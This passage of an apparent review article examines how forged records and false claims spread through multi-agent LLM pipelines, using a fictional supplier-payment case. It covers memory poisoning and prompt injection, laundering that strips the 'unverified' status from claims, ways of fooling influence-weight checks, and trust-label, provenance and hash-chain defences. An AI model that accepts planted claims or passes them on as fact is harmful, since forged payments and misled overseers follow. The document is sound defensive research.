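Wang and Mannby suggest that an agent that delegates also loses an occasion to verify the record. With the stacked forgery, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 tool-use turns when it searched the files and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this a hypothesis because they didn't force or forbid a look at the original record while keeping everything else the same. It is consistent with their observation that the attack failed in a code repository, where one search can verify a claim.

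The channel also affects whether models accept a false record. Models accepted the same forged report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's tool result, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a fellow agent.

### Passing an error to a third agent

To measure the next handoff, Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker misled a worker, and the worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the source. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, served as the aggregator. When the worker was honest, they made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had misled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials, or 99%.

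This is unsurprising, since the aggregator had nothing to compare the report with. The company's payer would be in the same position if it received only the case note. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the source, the error rate dropped to 0 in 780, although the workers were still wrong as often as before.

Agents also skip such comparisons when nobody is attacking them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 recorded runs on two benchmarks and put 78 (53.1%) in a category for orchestrators that accept a single response without cross-checking it. The category is fairly broad, since the paper's example is an orchestrator that planned four searches and then answered without running any. One of the benchmarks also used only a single agent. The count is evidence that missing cross-checks are common, but it doesn't mean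 that half of all agent pipelines would accept a forgery.

Bappy and colleagues then attacked a ten-agent pipeline. Text planted in retrieved pages, and false plans and reviews, travelled through four to six handoffs. The pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks of any kind. Success rates varied little between three models, so they conclude that the structure of a pipeline matters more than the model. This finding and Wang and Mannby's appear to conflict but can both be right, because the choice of reader affects how often a false report enters the pipeline, and the structure affects whether anything stops it afterwards. Wang and Mannby put a much weaker model in the reader's place, whereas Bappy and colleagues gave all ten agents the same model each time and compared three fairly capable ones.

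### How an error changes form

A wrong account number is useful to a thief only if it stays the same, but other errors change as agents calculate with them and write about them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this with four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing the filings.

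The experimenters altered 346 numbers across 140 questions immediately after the researcher's step. They raised or lowered dollar amounts, for instance, by 15% to 40%. In the paper's illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the altered figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the result as sound reasoning.

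Singh and Pawar describe this as a Markov process, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. An error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative, and invisible. At each of the three boundaries, a check misses the error with an "escape probability" *s*. The chance that it gets past all three checks is then

*P* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

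The escape probabilities come from an experiment in which a program compared each agent's output with the correct figures and attached corrections before the next agent read it. A separate experiment without corrections measured how many errors two kinds of checker could flag at each stage.

| Output checked | GPT-4o, without the sources | Program with the correct figures | Checks with corrections |
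|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 75.4% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 51.7% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | No check |

The falling detection rates support early checking, but later checks may flag fewer errors either because the errors are harder to find or because they are no longer there. Without checks, the altered number was still present in 65.9% of cases after the writer and 60.7% at the end of the pipeline. With corrections, it remained in only 24.6% after the writer. If the 10.7% flagged by the last check is a share of all 346 errors, that check caught about two fifths of the errors still present, so an escape probability of 89.3% greatly understates its performance.

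The multiplication has a related problem. If the second check caught 51.7% of the errors missed by the first, the two together would catch about 88%. But in the paper's results, all three checks together flagged 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone, so the later checks must mostly have flagged errors that the first had already found. No check flagged the remaining 23.1%, more than twice the 10.6% that the model predicts.

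The measured survival rate was 16.2%, lower than 23.1%, probably because some wrong numbers dropped out of the text without any check. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and changes of format, but the overlap between the checks seems at least as important. Their model usefully describes how facts turn into prose, but its product formula overstates the effectiveness of a series of similar checks.

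### Why the final check changed so little

With no verification, 60.7% of the altered numbers survived to the final report. A check after the last agent reduced this to 58.4%, while checks after each of the first three agents reduced it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the final check ran after the report was complete. It had the correct figures but could only raise an alarm, not change or withhold the report, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points is probably variation between runs. In the separate experiment, a similar program flagged 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that could withhold reports might have stopped a large share of them.

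The verifiers that Wang and Mannby tested in a real product did much better. Without a verifier, 15 of 40 runs ended in error. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40, and a sceptical verifier, told only that the store might be unreliable, reduced it to 1 of 40.

Access to the original record does not by itself explain the contrast with the final check. In the simulated chain, access to the source eliminated the aggregators' errors, but the final check in the financial experiment also had the correct figures, and they made almost no difference. It is also unclear whether a verifier has to demand a quotation, because the sceptical verifier did no worse. The genuine record was still in the store, so the sceptical verifier may have checked it without being asked. With 40 runs of each method, the experiment can't show which works better.

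The more likely explanation is that the verifiers worked before the orchestrator gave its answer, so their doubts could still change it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this. Its software splits messages between agents into single claims, compares these with confirmed claims, and blocks or returns the contradictory ones. In its strictest setting, the software kept the false claim out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. When it still detected errors but did not block or return them, the figure was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and this version used the most computation of all those tested.

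Corrections also have drawbacks. In the financial experiment, only one of the 266 interventions by the checks with corrections rejected a correct number. But in 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one. The reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for the version with a final check. Correct figures don't raise that score, so it understates the benefit of corrections.

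### How the layout affects the spread

The supplier pipeline is a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and in a mesh most agents communicate directly. Xie and colleagues model the spread of one false claim through any such layout. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*, then

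*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))].

Here β is the chance that a message from one misled agent convinces another, and δ is the chance that a convinced agent later drops the claim. The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. With β = 0.37, three misled agents together have a 75% chance of convincing another, because 1 − 0.63³ = 0.75.

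The researchers fitted this model to real runs and got β = 0.92 for a chain, 0.67 for a star and 0.37 for a mesh. Although β was lowest in the mesh, the false claim reached 98% of agents there, compared with 92% in the chain and all of them in the star. The mesh's extra connections made up for the weaker effect of each message. These runs are a severe test because the researchers put the false claim in the first agent's standing instructions, which carry more authority than a document.

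Xie and colleagues also derived a warning sign for early growth, β ρ(*A*) > δ, which they call a heuristic. Here ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the matrix of connections, a measure of how strongly the layout feeds messages back into itself. In a one-way chain ρ(*A*) is zero, so the rule predicts no growth even though a false account number can still reach the payer. The rule is therefore of little use for the supplier pipeline.

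In a star network, a false claim spreads much further when it starts with the central agent. It then reached the whole system in both products tested. When the claim started with an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one product and 15.9% in the other. The central agent filters what the outer agents send, but no other part of the system filters the central agent's mistakes.

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also found stars the most vulnerable. It measured how often hidden instructions reached an agent with the power to act on them. Averaged over three frameworks, three models and two kinds of goal, the instructions succeeded 64% of the time in stars, 61% in trees, 57% in rings, 54% in chains and 51% in meshes. Meshes were the least vulnerable here, although in the work of Xie and colleagues a false claim spread through nearly all of one. Liang, Yin and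 colleagues counted an instruction only if it reached one particular agent and made it act, while Xie and colleagues counted a false claim as soon as any agent relied on it.

These comparisons have another weakness, because changing the layout also changes the amount of communication unless the researchers hold that amount fixed (*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, 2026). A mesh may spread errors because of its shape or because its agents send more messages.

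Whether the agents share a source seems to matter more than their exact layout. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in six layouts on questions that require several documents, giving errors either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared input. An error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, but a shared error lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

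In the supplier company, a second reader that searches the same mailbox would find the same forged notice. Its agreement with the first reader would add no evidence, but the reviewer might treat it as confirmation. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how agents repeat an unsupported claim to each other and take their agreement as a sign that it is correct.

### Calculating the risk for the supplier company

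Let *p* be the chance that the reader accepts a forged notice, *r* the chance that a handoff passes the false number on, *h* the number of handoffs, and *d* the detection rate of a check. The share of forged notices that lead to a payment is then

*P* = *p* × *r*ʰ × (1 − *d*).

The company could start with 12% for *p*, Haiku's error rate on the gloss (22 of 180), and 99% for *r*, from the simulated chain. The reader, summariser, reviewer and payer make three handoffs, so without a check the result is 0.12 × 0.99³ ≈ 11.6%. A check that catches 80% of the remaining cases leaves 11.6% × 0.2 ≈ 2.3%.

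If all four forged notices a month passed the check on arrival, the company would make between five and six wrong payments a year without a further check and about one a year with one. The inputs come from fictional facts and two-way questions, so these figures are only illustrative. The calculation is more useful for finding which rate matters most.

| Reader accepts the notice | Each handoff passes it on | Paid without a check | Paid with an 80% check |
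|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 99% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| 12% | 90% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 76% | 99% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

The 76% is Haiku's error rate on the stacked forgery. Moving from the gloss to that forgery raises the risk more than sixfold, while a much lower pass-on rate reduces it by only a quarter. Extra agents also give little protection if each sees only the previous agent's note. With ten handoffs at a 99% pass-on rate, the risk without a check would still be 10.9%.

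The formula assumes that the chance at each step doesn't depend on what happened at earlier steps. The check must therefore catch 80% of the notices that deceived the reader, not just 80% of all forged notices. This assumption may well be false, because a well-made forgery is likely to get past both the reader and the check. Suppose the 20% of forged notices that the check misses include the entire 12% that the reader accepts. The check would then prevent no thefts, and the risk would stay at 11.6%. If instead the check caught every notice that the reader accepts, the risk would be zero. An overall detection rate of 80% is compatible with any risk between these values.

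The evidence on independence is mixed. The overlapping checks in the financial experiment clearly violate it, as do errors in a shared source. Wang and Mannby found a weaker connection between errors in two separate runs. In Codex, the delegating system failed on 20 of the 58 facts that the weaker model got wrong when working alone, compared with about 14 expected under independence. In Claude Code, the overlap was small enough to be chance. The company can avoid assuming independence by running test forgeries through the whole pipeline and counting the resulting payments, although it would need many forgeries to measure a rate as low as 2.3%.

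Yu and colleagues use a more detailed method that also starts from separate measurements. They run each agent with and without an error, measure how much its input and output change, and combine the results along the connections between agents. The predictions ranked conditions well, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler method that related the initial error directly to the final output had a correlation of 0.47. The predicted size of the effect was less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method. The company could therefore use this approach to compare two designs, but the size estimates are too inaccurate to forecast its losses.

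### Where to place a check

In the formula, a check's position matters only if the detection rate changes along the chain, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. With GPT-4o's rates from the financial experiment, a check on the first agent's output would catch 72.0% and leave 3.3% of forged notices, while one on the last agent's output would catch 50.9% and leave 5.7%. Unlike a cost figure, an account number stays distinct when written into prose, so the gap would probably be smaller for the supplier company, though the case note may lack the sender's address.

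An early check also helps keep the new number out of the agents' memory, but it can't catch a false number that enters later, for instance through a message that the reviewer looks up itself. The company therefore also needs a policy check just before the payment, which can stop the transfer however the number came in.

Checking every message in full would take a lot of computation in a larger system. Xie and colleagues compared fully checking all uncertain claims with full checking only for agents that collect, summarise or decide. The narrower version kept the false claim out of the final result in 93% of runs, compared with 94% for the broader one, and used about half as much computation for each usable result. In the supplier pipeline, those agents are the summariser and the reviewer.

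The reviewer should see the notice itself and the account number on file, because a second opinion based only on the case note would mostly repeat its errors. In the product test by Wang and Mannby, an orchestrator that had to read the record itself made no errors in 40 runs. Reading the record wouldn't be enough against a forgery without giveaways, which deceived even the strong models. For the check before payment, the company should use evidence from outside the mailbox, such as the telephone call to the supplier, so that a notice that deceives the reader doesn't automatically pass the second check.

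## Keeping doubts attached to a claim as it is passed on

Suppose the reader reports the forged notice accurately: "The sender says the account has changed. This has not been confirmed." The summariser writes in the case note, "The supplier reports that its account has changed." When the case closes, the payer saves a note for later cases: "The supplier's account has changed."

Both rewrites are ordinary shortening. The first replaced an unknown sender with the supplier and dropped "not confirmed". The second dropped the fact that this was only a report. The new account number stayed the same throughout, and nothing in the last sentence distinguishes it from one an employee has checked by telephone.

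### How often rewriting removes the doubt

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this "verification-status laundering" and measured how often it happens without an attacker. Small open-weight models received claims that someone had authorised an action, each with a mark saying that nobody had verified the claim. They then wrote summaries or shorter memory notes. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sorted 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without knowing which model had written them. They used four categories:

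- Preserved: a later reader would clearly see that the claim is unverified.
- Weakened: the text still names who made the claim or suggests confirming it, but no longer says that it is unverified.
- Lost: the text states the authorisation as a fact.
- No claim: the authorisation itself has disappeared.

The doubt was missing entirely from 10% to 13% of the summaries, depending on the annotator, and from 36% to 90% of the memory notes, depending on the model that wrote them.

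| Model | Summaries that lost the doubt | Memory notes that lost it | Memory notes that lost or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 44% | 46% |

Almost all the summaries that dropped the doubt came from the smallest model. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept the doubt in every summary but lost it in nine out of ten memory notes, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the model. A company that has tested its summariser therefore still knows little about whether its memory notes keep doubts attached to claims.

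Such counts depend heavily on the choice of judge. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, classified 75% of the same summaries as having lost the doubt. A simple search for the original mark would also exaggerate the problem, because some notes expressed the doubt in other words. The two strong annotators agreed on most items, but there are no human labels to compare them with.

Models that had to approve or refuse risky actions approved at most 5% of them when the mark was visible, but 57% to 81% after a summary and a memory step. The visible mark also led them to refuse about two thirds of the harmless requests. It made them more cautious in general without helping them tell good requests from bad ones.

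This part of the study used only 56 actions, 40 risky and 16 harmless, all of which Hu wrote by hand. Most of the models in the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Current commercial models may well keep more of the doubt, but Haiku's summaries in Wang and Mannby's experiment still lost some of it.

### Why better wording was not enough

Using a better summariser helped only modestly. When Hu replaced the smallest model with Llama-3.1-8B, the words expressing doubt survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the approving models still accepted 43% to 48% of the risky actions, about ten percentage points fewer than before. Some summaries stated the authorisation in the main clause and put the caveat in a short sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the claim. Telling the summariser to preserve the doubt solved the problem for two models but only partly for the Qwen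 family.

Adding a warning afterwards also had a limited effect. When the doubt had disappeared from a note, a warning at the end reduced approvals by 15 to 27 percentage points, but they stayed far above the level with the original mark. The same warning worked better right next to the claim, although only four notes per model allowed this comparison because the other eleven no longer contained the claim. Naming who made the claim was generally a weaker signal than the word "unverified", so "the supplier reports" would not be an adequate warning in the case note.

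Hu also told the approving models to accept only verified authorisations. This worked for two models, but it made the smallest one more susceptible and caused another to refuse many legitimate requests.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* describes a similar result from Shub Argha of Arcade.dev. A warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation, an industry body, calls this a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary". The foundation doesn't explain how Argha defined contamination or give the number of cases, so the figures show little more than that such warnings partly help.

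Putting a doubt in a structured format doesn't reliably preserve it when a model rewrites the data. Hu expressed the doubt either in prose or in a status field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the doubt in all 40 prose cases but in only 10% of the JSON cases. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, preserving the doubt in 85% to 88% of those cases and in 20% to 25% of the prose cases. The status therefore has to be stored where the model can't rewrite it.

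### Does a tool's answer justify a claim?

Passing through a tool can also make a claim appear better supported than it is. Suppose the reviewer calls a tool named "risk check", which is another language model. The model reads the case note and answers that the change looks genuine. The software stores this answer as a tool result, alongside results from the company's databases.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a poorly supported claim gains high status by passing through a trusted interface, although no step has added support for it. They count a step as adding support only if it brings in a new observation or applies an independently validated rule of inference, such as a calculation. Using a more fluent or more capable model does not by itself add support.

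Their main argument starts from three assumptions about common agent software:

1. It treats statements by agents and answers from tools as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation.
3. It lets text from language models influence how firmly it accepts a claim.

When an agent sends a claim it has made to a tool that contains another language model, the tool's answer counts as an observation under the second assumption and can raise the status of the original claim under the third. One generated statement then supports another, which Romanchuk and Bondar call "self-licensing". They conclude that a better model can't remove the circularity and that developers should instead separate tools into three classes. Observers read the state of the world, computations transform existing observations, and generators produce new statements, which should never count as observations.

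The paper is a theoretical argument without experiments, and its conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. The supplier case is a useful test because several of its tools do check something.

The format check on the account number is a computation, and it supports only the claim that such a number could exist. A query of the payment file is an observation, and it counts against the notice because it returns a different number. A mailbox search is also an observation, but it shows only that the mailbox contains the notice. The record must therefore include what each tool observed as well as the tool's class.

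A language model that opens the original files is a harder case, because it is a generator but can add evidence that the first agent didn't have. This may be why the verifiers in Wang and Mannby's product test prevented most errors. Without opening any new file, a model might also detect that a notice is older than the record it is meant to correct. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that a second model's approval isn't evidence merely because it arrives through a tool, but checks by models can still be useful. The software can store the verifier's verdict as an opinion and the passage it found as evidence.

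For any such tool, the company can ask whether the answer would probably have been different if the notice were forged. A forgery would probably change the answer from the telephone call to the supplier, but not the result of the format check.

### Storing the claim as a record

Hu recommends carrying the verification status separately from the text, as structured data attached to a particular claim, but did not build or test such a system. In the supplier company, ordinary software could create this record when the notice arrives:

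| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's account number is now the one in the notice |
| Source | The stored original of the email |
| Origin | Outside mail |
| Verification status | Unchecked |
| Checker | Nobody yet |
| Checked against | Nothing yet |
| Time | Arrival of the email; later, also the time of the check |
| Derived from | No earlier claim |

The agents can read the record and refer to it by an identifier, but they have no tool that changes its fields. The summariser may still write "the account has changed". When the payer proposes a payment to that account, the software looks up the account number and finds the status "unchecked". After the telephone call, the software enters the employee's name, the number called, the time and the result. The origin remains "outside mail", because checking a claim does not change where it came from.

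Software can match an account number exactly, but a claim such as "the supplier accepts late payment" may be completely reworded as agents pass it on. The software may then have to reconstruct the link between the new wording and the original claim.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses a more technical record for agents' memory. Each entry contains its writer, a digest of the original data, a digest of the model's input at the time, a trust level, links to the earlier entries it came from, and a timestamp. These links only show where the content may have come from, so Wang and colleagues, in their survey, label such a link a "candidate" when nobody has recorded whether the earlier item supports the claim.

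Structured memory can also improve ordinary answers. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a memory system that separately stores verbatim passages, cues for finding them, and factual claims. Each claim must cite at least one passage, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best competing system. It did especially well on questions about contradictions and on those it should decline to answer. On a second test, LoCoMo, it led in three of four categories but trailed the best competitor, 70.2 to 74.8, on questions that combine several facts.

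These results measure quality as judged by language models, and the conversations contained no planted forgeries. The forged notice could give MEMIR a valid supporting passage for a false claim. A link to a source makes the claim checkable, but someone still has to decide how far to trust the source.

### The lowest-trust rule

Several security designs give each item a trust level and let a derived item take the lowest level among its inputs. If *c* derives from the items *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

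*t*(*c*) = min(*t*(*p*₁), …, *t*(*p*ₙ)).

*APPA* (2026) uses this minimum when an agent combines data, and *Kairos* (2026) likewise treats a combination of trusted and untrusted values as untrusted. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks, so a model can't raise a claim's trust level by rewriting it.

The supplier company could use level 0 for unchecked outside data, 1 for its own routine records, and 2 for data that an employee has confirmed. The old account number has level 2, the purchase order has level 1, and the forged notice has level 0. A case note that draws on all three takes the lowest of their levels, min(2, 1, 0) = 0. The reviewer compares this note with the payment file, which has level 2, and approves it, so the approval has level min(0, 2) = 0. The payment request is based on the approval, so it also has level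 0. Without the notice, the note would have level min(2, 1) = 1. Two levels would be simpler, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that they lose the ordering that finer rules need.

The rule also has to cover decisions. Suppose an untrusted email asks the company to pay an invoice today, and the agent pays it early to the correct account. The account number is trustworthy, but the email determined whether the payment went out. *SPA* handles this by passing the low trust level on to every step that depends on an untrusted condition.

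A level of 0 doesn't mean a claim is false. If the supplier had really changed its account, its notice would have the same level as the forgery.

### When almost everything is untrusted

The lowest-trust rule can lower a trust level but never raise it, so untrusted labels accumulate. Suppose one item in ten comes from outside and each note draws on five items chosen at random. About 59% of the notes (0.9⁵) are then trusted. If each note in the next round draws on five of these notes, about 7% are trusted, and a round later almost none are.

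The company would reach this point even sooner, because every case begins with an outside supplier's invoice. All 2,000 case notes a month would have level 0, and the label would no longer separate the 4 forged cases from the rest. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem "label creep". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of the field, also finds that excessive marking is common in systems that pass labels through every operation.

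The company can track doubts more precisely by giving the invoice amount and the account number separate records, so that a doubtful account number doesn't lower the level of an amount copied from the purchase order. This works if ordinary software copies both values. If a language model reads everything and writes a new note, nobody can yet reliably track which input produced which value, which *Kairos* describes as an open problem. *Kairos* therefore requires that anything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything the agent has read before.

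*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that estimates which messages influenced an answer and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer therefore needs only their labels. The method requires additional model calls, but the untrusted messages left out can't affect the new answer.

Ouyang and Hou instead give each link between an earlier item *p* and a new note *c* a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and ignore links at or below a threshold τ. They number their levels the other way round, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside data, so the new note takes the highest remaining number:

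level(*c*) = max { level(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }.

The simplest version gives everything in the model's input a weight of 1, so it still marks too many notes. In another version, a second language model estimates how strongly each item influenced the note. This reduces the number of marks but can remove marks that should stay. In one scripted test, the weights along a chain of five notes were 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first four notes would inherit the warning but the fifth would not.

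If no link exceeds the threshold, the software treats the new note as trusted. An attacker could exploit this with text that makes the second model underestimate the text's influence. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and suggest that a cautious user could make "untrusted" the default, which would bring back some of the unnecessary marks.

### Rules for raising trust again

Without a way to raise trust, a genuine change of account could never take effect. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested removing the rule for raising trust from a memory system that ties each item's authority to its origin. The system still stopped every attack, but it completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

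Louck allows outside information to influence a payment or similar action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or a user authorises that particular action. *PerMIT* (2026) also relies on confirmation. Its software shows the exact stored text to whoever decides whether to trust it. If they accept it, the software copies the text into a new trusted entry and leaves the original marked as untrusted.

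| Rule for raising trust | In the supplier company | How a thief could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Several items agree | Three messages give the same new number | Send three messages |
| Two independent trusted sources agree | The bank's records and a supplier register both show the number | Compromise both, or one system that feeds both |
| A person approves | An employee sees the number and accepts it | Make the notice convincing, or count on a hasty approval |
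| A model finds little influence | The software ignores the notice as a source of the note | Write the notice so that the model underrates it |

Requiring only that messages agree is the weakest of these rules, because the thief can produce as many messages as needed. Louck therefore counts only sources that have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative units, and share no earlier data source.

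In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded in 67% of cases. When the two sources shared an earlier system, the attacker still succeeded in 67% of cases if the software simply counted sources, but in none if it recognised the connection. Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two. The company can use this protection only if it knows how its sources depend on each other. For example, a register that copies account numbers from suppliers' emails would look independent of those emails but would not be.

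Human approval needs fewer systems but depends on what the person does. Showing the employee the exact text prevents a model from misleading them with a summary. In Louck's design, each approval also works only once, for one action with a fixed payee and amount, so a thief can't get approval for one account and substitute another. Neither measure helps if the employee judges the notice by its logo. Security in *PerMIT* also depends on the decision to accept.

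The employee therefore still has to call the supplier before approving, which is feasible for 40 notices a month. If the over-marking led to 2,000 requests for approval, only one in 500 would involve a forgery, and employees would probably start approving them without checking.

### Tests of provenance-aware memory

Ouyang and Hou tested their design, MemLineage, against three attacks and compared it with an unprotected memory and one that only checked signatures. The attacks were an entry from an unknown writer, a poisoned entry that the agent stored in the normal way, and a false claim that the agent itself produced by summarising outside text. The unprotected memory failed against all three. Signatures stopped only the first, because the agent had properly signed the entries in the other two. MemLineage stopped all three because it also checked where each entry came from.

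This comparison used scripted behaviour instead of live models, so it confirms the logic of the design but gives no estimate of real attack rates. A second test used six simulated banking attacks on a live model. When tool outputs were deliberately made dangerous, the agent failed in all six attacks without the protection and in none with it. Under ordinary settings, the unprotected agent failed in only one.

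Louck ran a larger comparison with eight models. A direct attack planted a false value in memory. The laundering attacks disguised the value's origin by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several items that agreed. The table shows how often the attacker's action was carried out.

| Rule for trusting memory | Direct attack | Laundering attacks, average |
|---|---|---|
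| No protection | 84% | 68% |
| Judge the content | 0% | 68% |
| Follow links to earlier items | 0% | 47% |
| Track data within one session, assume stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Bind trust to the original source | 0% | 0% |

All five approaches allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. When that confirmation was missing, origin-bound memory asked for the user's approval, while three of the others allowed these legitimate actions automatically.

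Louck designed the winning system, wrote the scenarios and implemented the competing rules, so the gap between the systems may not hold in other tests. The absence of successful attacks on the winning system also follows largely from its design, because ordinary software rejects an unconfirmed outside value whatever the model outputs. Reconstructions of four published attacks did not succeed against the system either, in 1,152 trials.

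The rule for following links resembled MemLineage and treated an item as trusted when its origin was unclear. Louck also tested three models with the stricter default, which treats such items as untrusted. It reduced the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but it blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

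The test most relevant to rewriting used Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to extract and merge facts. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without protection and in none with Louck's system. With 96 trials, the true success rate against Louck's system could still be as high as about 4%. The labels survived the rewriting because Louck's system kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 changed.

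These results assume that the software labels each item's origin correctly when it arrives. The system also doesn't stop an untrusted memory from slanting an answer that no payment or similar action depends on. Louck tested the memory of single agents and excluded memory shared between agents. In the supplier pipeline, the reader's software would have to send the record with each handoff, and the payer's software would need a way to check that nobody had changed "unchecked" to "confirmed" in between.

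## Recording and signing each step

Once the status of the new account number is stored in a record outside the agents' text, a thief or a dishonest employee can alter that record instead of deceiving an agent. Changing "unchecked" to "confirmed" would release the payment. Signatures and hash chains can reveal such a change, but only if the software recorded enough at the time and nobody can replace the whole record undetected.

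### What each record has to contain

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a signed record for each output an agent releases. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a signed record for each exchange between two agents, with digests of the input and the output. Neither record contains everything needed to check the supplier case later, so this table combines their fields and adds a few others.

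| Field | In the summariser's record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Digests of the notice and the reader's report | Whether a document someone produces now is the one the agent received |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Which model to run again |
| Instructions and tools | Digests of the standing prompt and the tool list | Whether someone changed the agent before the case |
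| Tool calls | Each call, with its arguments and a digest of the result | What the agent looked up |
| Output | Digest of the case note | Whether the reviewer received the same note |
| Time | Creation and expiry | The order of events |
| Parent record | Digest of the reader's record | Which step came before |
| Nonce | A random number that should appear only once | Whether someone has submitted an old record again |
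| Signer | Identifier of the signing key | Whose software vouched for the record |

It is easy to forget to record the prompt version. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, notes that a one-line edit to an agent's standing instructions can change its behaviour without leaving a trace in ordinary monitoring. Quadri's open-source software therefore hashes 18 settings, including the instructions, the model and the tools, and reports any difference. Zhou also hashes the tool list, but a closed-source tool's hash covers only its public description, so the tool's owner could change the code without changing the hash.

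Zhou's log stores digests and leaves the documents with the parties, who produce them during an investigation. This keeps supplier data out of the log, but someone has to preserve the originals, because the digest of a lost email proves almost nothing. An attacker could recover a short value, such as an account number, by hashing each possible number and looking for a match, so the software should add a random value before hashing and store it with the original.

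The agent shouldn't write its own record, since a hidden instruction could make it write a false one. In Liu and Yu's design, the software around the agent hashes the output and signs the record with a key the agent can't access. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, go further and divide the recording among several systems. The user's software records the request, the agent's software records actions and delegations, and outside services record what they carried out. A shared identifier connects these records. In the supplier case, the bank's own record of the transfer could then be compared with the company's.

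### A chain of four records

Here is the supplier case as a hash chain. Each record *R*ᵢ stores the hash of the record before it, *h*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*R*ᵢ₋₁). The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Stored digest of the previous record | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader: found the notice, status "unchecked" | None | 3f1a |
| 2 | Summariser: wrote the case note, status "unchecked" | 3f1a | b72e |
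| 3 | Reviewer: approved the case note | b72e | 90c4 |
| 4 | Payer: proposed the payment | 90c4 | e58d |

Suppose an employee later changes the status in record 2 to "confirmed". This changes the record's digest to, say, 41d9. A program that checks the chain makes three comparisons:

1. Record 1 still has the digest 3f1a, which matches the value in record 2.
2. Record 2 now has the digest 41d9, but record 3 contains b72e. This comparison fails.
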